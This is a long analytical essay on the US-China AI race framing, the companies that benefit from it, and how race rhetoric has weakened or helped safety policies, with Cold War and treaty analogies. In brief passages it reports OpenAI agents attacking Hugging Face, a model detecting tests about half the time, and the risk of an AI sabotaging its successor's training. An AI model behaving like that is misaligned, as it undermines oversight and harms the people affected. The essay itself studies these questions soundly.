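| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Fewer limits on chip exports | Sales, including in China |
| Anthropic | China could surpass America if it builds powerful AI first | Stricter limits on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party wants to overtake America by 2030 | Faster building, government customers, looser copyright rules | Lower costs and more revenue |
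| Palantir and Scale AI | The country that puts AI into its armed forces fastest will win | More military spending on AI | Contracts |

Nvidia and Anthropic both argue from the rivalry with China but reach opposite conclusions about chip exports, and each conclusion suits the company that draws it. Each can also describe the other's position as helping China, since Nvidia says export controls push China to build its own chips and Anthropic says chip sales help China build better AI.

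People with no chips or models to sell also hold each of these views. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, thinks the race is real and that America could lose it. Its *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* criticizes the attempt to control China's access to technology and recommends working with allies to compete with China's cheap exports. *How the GAIN AI Act Could Hand the AI Hardware Race* (2025), an opinion article in Fair Observer, argues that tighter limits on chips would speed up China's efforts to replace them. Phenomenal World (2025) is more skeptical about why policy changed. It says the Washington consensus that security came before selling key technology to rivals began to break down when American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls.

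Nvidia won the argument over selling the H200 to China in January 2026, but Beijing discouraged purchases, and by May Nvidia had gained nothing from this. Advocates of chip controls had more success in Congress in November, helped by the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Neither side has been strong enough to settle the policy, so it is hard to believe that one interest controls what Washington does about the race.

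### The missile gap

The United States has entered races before in which the rival was much weaker than it seemed. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence analysts knew little about how many such missiles the Soviets were building, so they based their forecasts largely on what Soviet factories could produce. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and columnists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

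In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first usable photographs of Soviet territory. As more pictures came in, analysts cut their estimates of the Soviet missile force, and in September 1961 they put it at 10 to 25 missiles. Historians now think the Soviets had about four, far fewer than the United States had at the time.

Several groups had gained in the meantime. Kennedy had an issue to use against an administration that could not reveal what its secret spy planes had seen. Air Force intelligence, whose service would get most of the new missiles, gave high estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave much lower ones. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, yet the administration went on expanding its missile force. By 1967 America had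 1,000 Minuteman missiles, built by Boeing.

Not everyone who warned of the gap was lying. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and before the satellite pictures a cautious official had good reason to believe he might be telling the truth. The services' disagreement suggests that uncertain evidence let each believe what suited it.

AI differs from the missile gap in at least two ways. Anyone can see that China has good AI by testing the models its companies release. American officials who want to race also tend to say that their country is ahead, as Sacks and Michael do, whereas Kennedy said it had fallen behind. But there may be no Chinese state project to build superintelligence first, just as the missiles were missing, and satellite photographs cannot show whether China has that intention.

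A closer parallel comes from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman may have been exaggerating the national AI plan that China published that year, but that plan was an industrial strategy, and no AGI Manhattan Project has come to light since. OpenAI didn't get the government money and raised its billions from private investors such as Microsoft.

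### Building the bomb after Germany had dropped out

A large organization built for a race can continue after the race ends, as the original Manhattan Project did. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos the next month because the reason he had joined no longer applied. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

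The war against Japan was still going on, and many of those who stayed thought the bomb would end it sooner. But by then there were also other reasons to continue the project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned President Roosevelt that a project costing about $2 billion would face harsh investigation if it produced nothing. Decades later, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying at a dinner in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

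By the time Germany was no longer a rival, the Manhattan Project had another enemy, a budget to justify and thousands of people close to finishing something remarkable. A similar program to build AGI would gather similar reasons to continue. If intelligence agencies then found that China was not racing, Congress could stop the program, but its managers could argue for continuing by pointing to Russia, the money already spent, or the diseases that AGI might cure.

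### Does gaining from a claim show why someone makes it?

Some critics think those who benefit from the race don't believe in it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the race "simply a cover" that lets companies concentrate power and funding. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* accuses large technology companies of exploiting fears of China to block safety checks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims more cautiously that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit directly, and that some use the threat of Chinese dominance to recommend policies that would help them.

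Knowing that people benefit from an argument tells us little about whether they believe it. Doctors earn money from treating illness, and most sincerely think their patients are ill. Useful evidence includes how people behave when making the argument hurts their interests, what they thought before they had anything to gain, and whether their views change along with their interests.

Dario Amodei has argued for chip export controls at some financial risk to Anthropic. In November 2025 Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic needs, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chip controls would still help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, but if he cared only about money, he would have had good reason to keep quiet. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 controls,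 worked on existential risk at Oxford before he joined the National Security Commission on AI, so he was worried about dangerous technology before he had influence over chips. Axios's reporters found that Biden's aides were even blunter about beating China in background conversations than in public. The aides were still talking to reporters, but people who are only performing usually tone down their claims on background.

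Zuckerberg's case looks worse. Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competition, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. His view of China seems to have changed with Facebook's needs. But Beijing had kept Facebook out of the country throughout, and that rejection may have made him more hostile to the Chinese government.

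Evidence also suggests that the companies would resist regulation even without China. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined how large AI companies influence regulation in general. The arguments it found most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape, and neither depends on a foreign rival. If the race ended, the companies would lose one of their best arguments against regulation but keep several others.

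Money can also shape a debate without making anyone insincere. A company hires people who already think its work is important, and a foundation funds researchers whose views it finds convincing. These people then get more staff, more meetings with officials and more space in newspapers than equally sincere people without funding. An official who hears mostly from the funded group may conclude that informed people agree about the race. This is a better reason to worry about the beneficiaries than the suspicion that they are lying, and it applies equally to organizations that want AI to slow down.

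### Interests on the side of slowing down

Supporters of the race use the same reasoning against their opponents. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to convince Americans to stop building data centers. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, Kelly said that American politicians like him were "walking right into it". Sanders wanted rules that both countries would follow. Chinese companies would gain from an American pause that did not bind them, but that possible gain is not evidence of his reasons.

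American companies can gain from slowing down as well. If a rule slows every laboratory equally, the leader will probably stay ahead, and a large company can afford outside evaluators and audits more easily than a new one. Anthropic would benefit in both ways if it is ahead, and a reputation for caution probably helps it sell to businesses that worry about safety. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules and export controls. That was far less than Leading the Future had raised, but it came from a single company with a commercial interest in the outcome. Organizations that test models, such as METR, would get more work and influence if governments required testing, although METR accepted no payment for its assessment of Anthropic.

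Critics of the race have interests too. Triolo works for DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies doing business in China, and such companies do better when the two countries trade freely. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a less military foreign policy. Hashim co-wrote *When the chips are down* and edits Transformer, so the paper and the Transformer article are not independent.

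Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also helped fund RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Transformer lists among the groups that shaped Biden's approach to China. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation has therefore supported some of the people who made the case for chip controls, a publication that calls the race overstated, and OpenAI, which invoked China in every policy proposal it sent to the White House. Its funding doesn't predict what recipients think about China.

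## How racing China weakens safety measures, and where security concerns strengthen them

The argument that America must race China could weaken safety measures in five ways, whether people make it out of conviction or for profit. Supporters of a rule might have to prove that it won't help China. Officials might monitor foreign AI instead of American AI. Companies might loosen their standards because a competitor has none, more decisions might be made in secret, and foreign governments might stop trusting American proposals. But commercial competition and dislike of regulation can cause most of these effects without a race with China, and they explain several of the best-known cases better than the race does.

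### Who has to prove their case

When tests can't settle how dangerous an AI model is, much depends on who has the burden of proof. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have appeared. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason for precaution and added safeguards, but the uncertainty also left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

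Seeing AI development as a race with China encourages people to treat uncertainty about a rule's effects as a reason to oppose it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained does more for national security than any near-term reduction in risk from oversight. Someone who holds this belief can argue against a rule just by suggesting that it might cause delay. In a passage Abiri quotes from OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, the company warned that state rules "could" burden developers and "may" undermine national security, but did not estimate how much delay they would cause.

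Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, argued that it would help China win the AI race. Transformer reports that a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. California's economy also depends heavily on AI companies, so he had a reason to be cautious about regulating them that did not involve China.

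A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Opponents could have made the same argument about China against both bills. The main difference was that SB 53 relied on disclosure and left out the stricter duties companies had fought.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The House passed the ban in May as a small part of a large tax and spending bill, so the vote is weak evidence of what representatives thought of AI. In July the Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it by 99 to 1. Many of those 99 senators regularly call China a threat, but they also cared about protecting children, artists or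 their states' right to make laws.

The race argument failed more clearly here than in any of the other cases, because the body that had to authorize the measure considered it on its own and refused. In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order, which needed no vote, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, the same month.

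### The institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

The race with China may take up time that officials could spend on other questions. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, write that Washington officials often ask them who is winning. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". These remarks are weak evidence about officials in general, because people who work on China naturally hear many questions about it.

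In 2025 Britain and the United States both renamed the government institutes that test AI and changed their priorities. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or free speech. In June the U.S. Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones.

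The American change fits the claim that attention has moved to rivals, but dislike of regulation probably mattered at least as much. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which someone trying to securitize AI would be unlikely to say. British ministers made a similar change even though Britain is not trying to build superintelligence before China does. At the time, they wanted economic growth and good relations with the new American administration.

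Neither government stopped testing models for dangerous capabilities. The American center's work on foreign models can also help with safety, because anyone can download many of the Chinese ones and misuse them.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. In April 2025 it added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Rodriguez sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which omits these conditions, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

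The clause refers to any developer and names no country. OpenAI added it three months after DeepSeek released R1, so the company may have had Chinese competitors in mind, but Google or xAI could trigger the clause just as easily. Fortune (2025) also reports criticism that the same update made testing for disinformation voluntary. A company worried mainly about China would have had good reason to keep that testing mandatory, because a hostile government could use a model to spread propaganda.

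Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a pledge to pause training. According to PC Gamer, the original 2023 version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

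The old pledge was weaker than it sounded because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards under some conditions, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 this required an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic had therefore begun loosening the pledge before Trump returned to office.

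Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They note that the old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would trigger expensive safeguards. They disliked the new version at first but came to see more good in it because Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

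Anthropic's post about the change does not mention China, and one detail suggests that China was not the main reason for it. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to protect its models against theft by states once they reached higher levels of capability. Version 3.0 turned this standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. A company that rewrote its rules out of fear of China would probably have kept that promise. A better explanation is the burden of keeping it while American competitors do not.

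China may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which competitiveness had displaced safety, and federal officials often cite China when they refuse to regulate. If the race argument helped prevent rules that would have bound every American company, it also contributed to Anthropic's unwillingness to stop alone. Amodei had made the argument himself in 2023, when he told Congress that a pause would hand AI's power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

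Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps two conditional promises to delay AI that can dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic will wait until its safety measures are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such an AI, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if it has such an AI, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In that case, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The July 2026 version still lists an appendix on competitors.

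Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety, but Anthropic means a lead over every company. If the United States were two years ahead of China but OpenAI were two weeks behind Anthropic, the promise would not apply. A national lead makes this kind of safety measure possible only if American companies also stop racing one another.

The policy also covers AI that speeds up its own development. Once a model can double the pace of progress, Anthropic plans to log all important development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior, to start ambitious security projects, and to publish reports reviewed by an outside expert. None of these plans includes a pause. The company told investors in November that it had reached this point, but at least under version 3.0, that did not by itself commit it to slower research.

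### How safe is safe enough?

In their documents about dangerous AI, companies rarely state how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that arms-race talk has helped AI companies fill this gap with their own weak standards, especially for military uses.

Their model of how to do it properly is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr wanted technical experts to estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, and elected representatives and regulators to decide how much harm is tolerable, taking public attitudes into account. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people exposed. Experts who also decide how much harm is tolerable are making a choice that belongs to the public in a democracy.

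Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements for equipment. In one common scheme, a safety system at the third of four levels may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets the requirement in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the same term for arguments that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how improbable it must be. An official who knows the term from aircraft or power plants may think that someone has checked the AI just as thoroughly.

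They expect the result to hurt the United States in its competition with China. If armed forces adopt commercial models in a hurry, an adversary can tamper with the training data or the software the models depend on, and unreliable AI may cause mistakes in war. Secrecy makes such problems harder to notice, because companies conceal how they build their systems and the military classifies how it uses them. In their main example, the Pentagon replaced a task force that was developing ways to evaluate AI with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and released few details about its plans for testing.

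The nuclear industry gives a clearer warning about secrecy than anything yet known about AI. In December 1949 the government plant at Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret military experiment. People living downwind found out in 1986. The same arms race produced both the Hanford release and Starr's careful public reasoning about risk, which suggests that safety depends on whether outsiders can see and challenge the decisions.

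Khlaaf and Myers West show that people use the arms race to justify haste, but do not identify any AI system that officials approved under a lower standard because of China. They also blame AI safety organizations, which they say distract from known failures by speculating about systems that escape control. That criticism has become much less convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

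The numbers Khlaaf and Myers West demand are also hard to get. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it sticks. But according to Rodriguez, testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its behavior in tests may not show how it behaves elsewhere. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that if nobody can measure a system's safety, it should stay out of weapons and power plants, whatever China does.

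### What foreign safety advocates hear

Race talk can also make it harder for people in other countries to argue for similar rules. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan's opening claim that America was racing for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is one remark, which Sacks passed on to Transformer, but it comes from one of the people whose work the race is said to hinder.

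International agreements offer more evidence, though it is harder to interpret. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, was to meet again. He blames rivalry for the weakness of such documents, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants limits that might bind it more tightly than the other. But governments often avoid binding promises on subjects that involve no military rivalry, and in 2023 few had studied advanced AI for long. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talks on AI despite the race, so lost trust has not made cooperation impossible.

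### Mutually Assured Deregulation

Abiri mainly argues that giving up rules to beat China harms national security itself. He points out that doing so makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and the country gains more security by being first than it loses by deploying AI with little oversight.

He doubts that a lead can last because AI spreads quickly. Matching GPT-3's performance cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. His evidence that the American lead on Arena fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent is weaker, because percentages on that scale mean little and companies on both sides have since improved. But Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months also supports his view.

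Advocates of speed can answer that a seven-month lead is enough if an intelligence explosion happens in that time. Abiri accepts that a short lead could be worth the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. His argument is therefore strongest against officials who want deregulation but do not expect superintelligence soon.

Abiri argues that clear rules can speed innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness are generally small. That finding is encouraging for rules like SB 53, which mostly take up staff time, but it is weak evidence about rules that make a laboratory wait. When AI progress accelerates, a laboratory loses more by waiting, while a safety report takes about as much work as before, so Abiri's argument holds for disclosure but is weaker for pauses.

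He argues that the security risks come in three stages. At first, poorly governed AI makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later it may help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually companies may deploy systems that nobody can control. In each case, an American model could cause the damage after an enemy steals it or buys access.

A Chinese model could do the same damage, and American rules do not bind its developer. This is a good reason to add protections that work no matter who built the model. Abiri mentions one, screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop a would-be attacker whether the advice came from Claude or DeepSeek.

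China also regulates its own AI companies, contrary to the idea that it will accept no rules. Abiri describes how Beijing relaxed its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, dropping a general licensing requirement, but still made companies file information about their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Much of this is political censorship, so it is not a model for American safety law, but Chinese companies have stayed close behind their American rivals under rules that Americans often describe as too heavy for a company to win the race.

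### Safety measures that security concerns helped bring about

Security concerns have also produced some of the most concrete protections in AI. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, mainly against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. They include software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, limits on who can use a model without that screening, and better protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic promises to keep these protections whatever its competitors do. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have published frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

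OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026 partly because of Astra's hacking ability, and it used the time for security work and further tests. Security concerns also led Washington to limit the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June.

These measures mostly keep dangerous AI away from bad people, which is not enough protection if the AI itself misbehaves. But some serve both purposes. To stop a spy on its staff, a company divides up access to sensitive systems, reviews code changes and records who did what. Anthropic recommends the same kinds of measures to stop an AI from secretly sabotaging the training of its successor. If a laboratory adopts them because it fears Chinese spies, it also becomes safer against its own models.

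Some protections may require help from security agencies. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that defending model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need assistance from the national security community. Their involvement would bring secrecy, so the public would have to rely on Congress or outside inspectors to check that the agencies had not used it to hide accidents.

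New laws in California, New York and the European Union show that the race argument does not always prevail. They expect the leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that its own policy and similar ones from its competitors helped to shape these requirements. OpenAI has had to explain how its practices meet them in a separate document, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons. It may have written that document more to comply with the law than out of fear of a rival.

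### Telling crowding out from coincidence

Race talk can crowd out safety work only if the two compete for the same limited resources. Suppose a US government institute has 1,000 days of testing time a year and uses 200 of them on Chinese models. If its budget is fixed, it has 200 fewer days for American models. If Congress funded the extra work because it worried about China, the institute has lost no testing time, and its staff may have learned methods that they can use on American models. Finding out which happened would require the institute's budget and test records, not just its name.

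When lawmakers or companies weaken a rule, several kinds of evidence could show whether China was the reason.

| Evidence | If the race with China was the cause | If something else was |
|---|---|---|
| Who mentions China | The people who made the decision | Mainly lobbyists on one side |
| Which protections go first | Those that slow American companies, while defenses against spies stay | Any that are expensive, including defenses against spies |
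| Countries and companies outside the race | They keep their safety rules | They loosen them too |
| What happens if China falls further behind | Support for rules recovers | Little changes |

Nobody has yet collected this evidence systematically. Researchers could compare similar bills in several states, record which ones opponents linked to China, and see whether those failed more often. They would have to account for lobbyists being likely to use their best arguments against the bills they fear most, since those bills may fail because of the lobbying rather than the link to China. Some analysts expect that blocking distillation and tightening chip controls will widen the gap with China. If that happens, the last row will become easier to check.

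Companies' views on federal regulation are another test of whether they worry more about American rivals or China, because a federal law would bind every American company but no Chinese one. A company that holds back on safety because of OpenAI or Google should welcome a law that also slows them down, while one that holds back because of China should oppose it unless China accepts the same limits. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic's 2026 policy also favors regulation that covers all the leading developers. Large companies may like rules for selfish reasons, and both may object once a law would slow them down. For now, their requests suggest that they worry more about losing ground to each other than to China.

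## Security arguments that call for restraint

People who want to slow AI down make security arguments too. Some say that AI nobody controls would endanger all of humanity, so Americans and Chinese face the same threat. Others put American security first, as supporters of the race do, but conclude that slower research or firmer limits would make the country safer. Governments have heard both kinds of argument before, about nuclear weapons, germ weapons and the ozone layer, and have sometimes acted on them.

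### Why humanity is hard to defend

Securitization theory has mostly dealt with states and similar groups, which easily come to see one another as threats. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) notes that it is harder to find an audience for a claim about everyone's survival. A president can ask Congress to protect Americans, but humanity has no parliament that could authorize emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a second reason from Buzan and Wæver's work, which is that an enemy gives a nation a clearer sense of its identity, and humanity has no such enemy.

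Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state. During the Cold War, for example, each side claimed to defend a way of life that many countries shared, and smaller rivalries often stayed limited because the larger one took priority. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "free world" is a referent object of this kind. Gideon Futerman, who replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024, thinks such a claim works much like a national one in practice because it still has a foreign enemy. A claim on behalf of all humanity would have to put rival states on the same side.

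Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote his dissertation on why states so rarely agree on restraint. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post, reproduces his summary. He argued that because no world government can act for humanity, humanity's safety depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders face two competing accounts of a danger. In one, a technology threatens everyone and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival will gain from the technology and the nation must get ahead.

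Sears thought three conditions decide which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups most influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threats. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions make leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger.

The agreement would not need many members. In another paper, Sears asked which of eight leading states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States could. Futerman's summary of the dissertation lists ten attempts to protect humanity from such dangers and describes four as at least partly successful.

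### The plan to control the atom

Physicists worried about a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and discuss joint control. They rejected the idea and agreed that someone should check that Bohr wasn't leaking secrets to the Russians.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy all bombs first and then set up controls. In December the Soviet Union and Poland abstained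 when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's plan, which went no further. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

Each side's position made sense if the other was the main danger. The American sequence required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its program while America still had bombs. The Soviet sequence required America to disarm before anyone could check whether others were arming. Sears's conditions all pointed to failure. Only one country had the bomb, so the balance of power was about to shift. The scientists who wanted control had less influence than the officials who wanted to keep America's lead. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, which suggests he would have trusted a Soviet weapon more than an American promise.

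Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, gives another reason why nuclear powers keep their weapons. States want a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call ontological security, and a country that sees itself as a nuclear power would lose part of its identity by disarming. Americans could become attached to leading in AI in the same way.

### Two agreements that got further

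President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. Germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say the United States also wanted to stop its adversaries from acquiring biological weapons, so a decision made for national reasons reduced the danger to everyone. Britain had proposed an international ban in 1968, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

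The members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no way to inspect one another. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military laboratories in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

The ozone agreement worked better. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them altogether. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had come out in favor of limits in 1986. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement,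 which gave those countries a reason to join.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Ozone layer, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states gave up | Enormous | Small for a country with nuclear weapons | None |
| Who would lose most | The United States and the Soviet Union | Countries with weapons programs | A few companies that could sell substitutes |
| How members could check | Disputed | No inspections | Production and trade figures |
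| Result | No agreement | A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke | Almost all use of CFCs ended |

These cases fit Sears's thesis, but military usefulness may be a simpler explanation. Governments restrained themselves most where the technology was least useful in war. Usefulness could have made leaders both think in national terms and refuse limits. If so, persuading people to talk about humanity instead of the nation would do less than Sears hoped. Testing the two explanations would require comparing equally useful technologies that people talked about in different ways. The spread of nuclear weapons comes close, since most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build them, even though they were as useful as ever. But the five recognized nuclear powers kept theirs, so the treaty also protected their advantage.

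If superintelligence would give its owner the advantages that Aschenbrenner expected, it resembles the bomb far more than it resembles CFCs. One important difference, Futerman points out, is that nobody has superintelligence yet. In 1946 one side had to trust the other to destroy bombs it already had, whereas America and China could agree not to build superintelligence while neither is sure of winning. Evidence that American laboratories are speeding up makes such an agreement harder to reach. The further ahead they look, the more their government would give up by agreeing, and the more reason Beijing has to ask America to stop first.

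### What the scientists' statements asked for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as macrosecuritization in the language of threat, because the signatories spoke of extinction and compared AI to dangers that had previously led to exceptional measures.

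However, the statement proposes no measures. That probably made it easier for competitors to sign, but it also left governments with no specific request to accept or reject. By the Copenhagen School's standard, it was only half of a securitizing move.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, published longer statements after meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. Participants in Beijing warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes." They thought that research and international governance could reduce most of the danger, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization in the language of risk. One of the limits they proposed, on recursive self-improvement, was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

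That limit would probably have allowed everything Anthropic reported about its own research in 2026, because people still supervised the work that Claude led. It would forbid a system from building its successor without human help. But a company's staff could comply with the wording and still lose control if they approved thousands of changes a day without reading them closely.

Because these statements had Chinese participants, scientists on both sides made the same claim in public, which is one advantage over Bohr's private warnings to Churchill and Roosevelt. But the participants could not commit their governments, and in Sears's theory the governments decide.

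### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Futerman used Sears's thesis to argue that *Situational Awareness* is dangerous as well as mistaken, because it can start a race by persuading officials that they are already in one. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three described an "existential race" with China and only one was clearly about the danger AI poses to humanity.

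These counts are weak evidence by themselves. A writer can discuss everyone's survival without using the word "humanity", and Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to controlling superintelligence. The essay's content is better evidence for Futerman's view. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary might steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He also rejected proposals to pause as "clearly not the way", with little argument.

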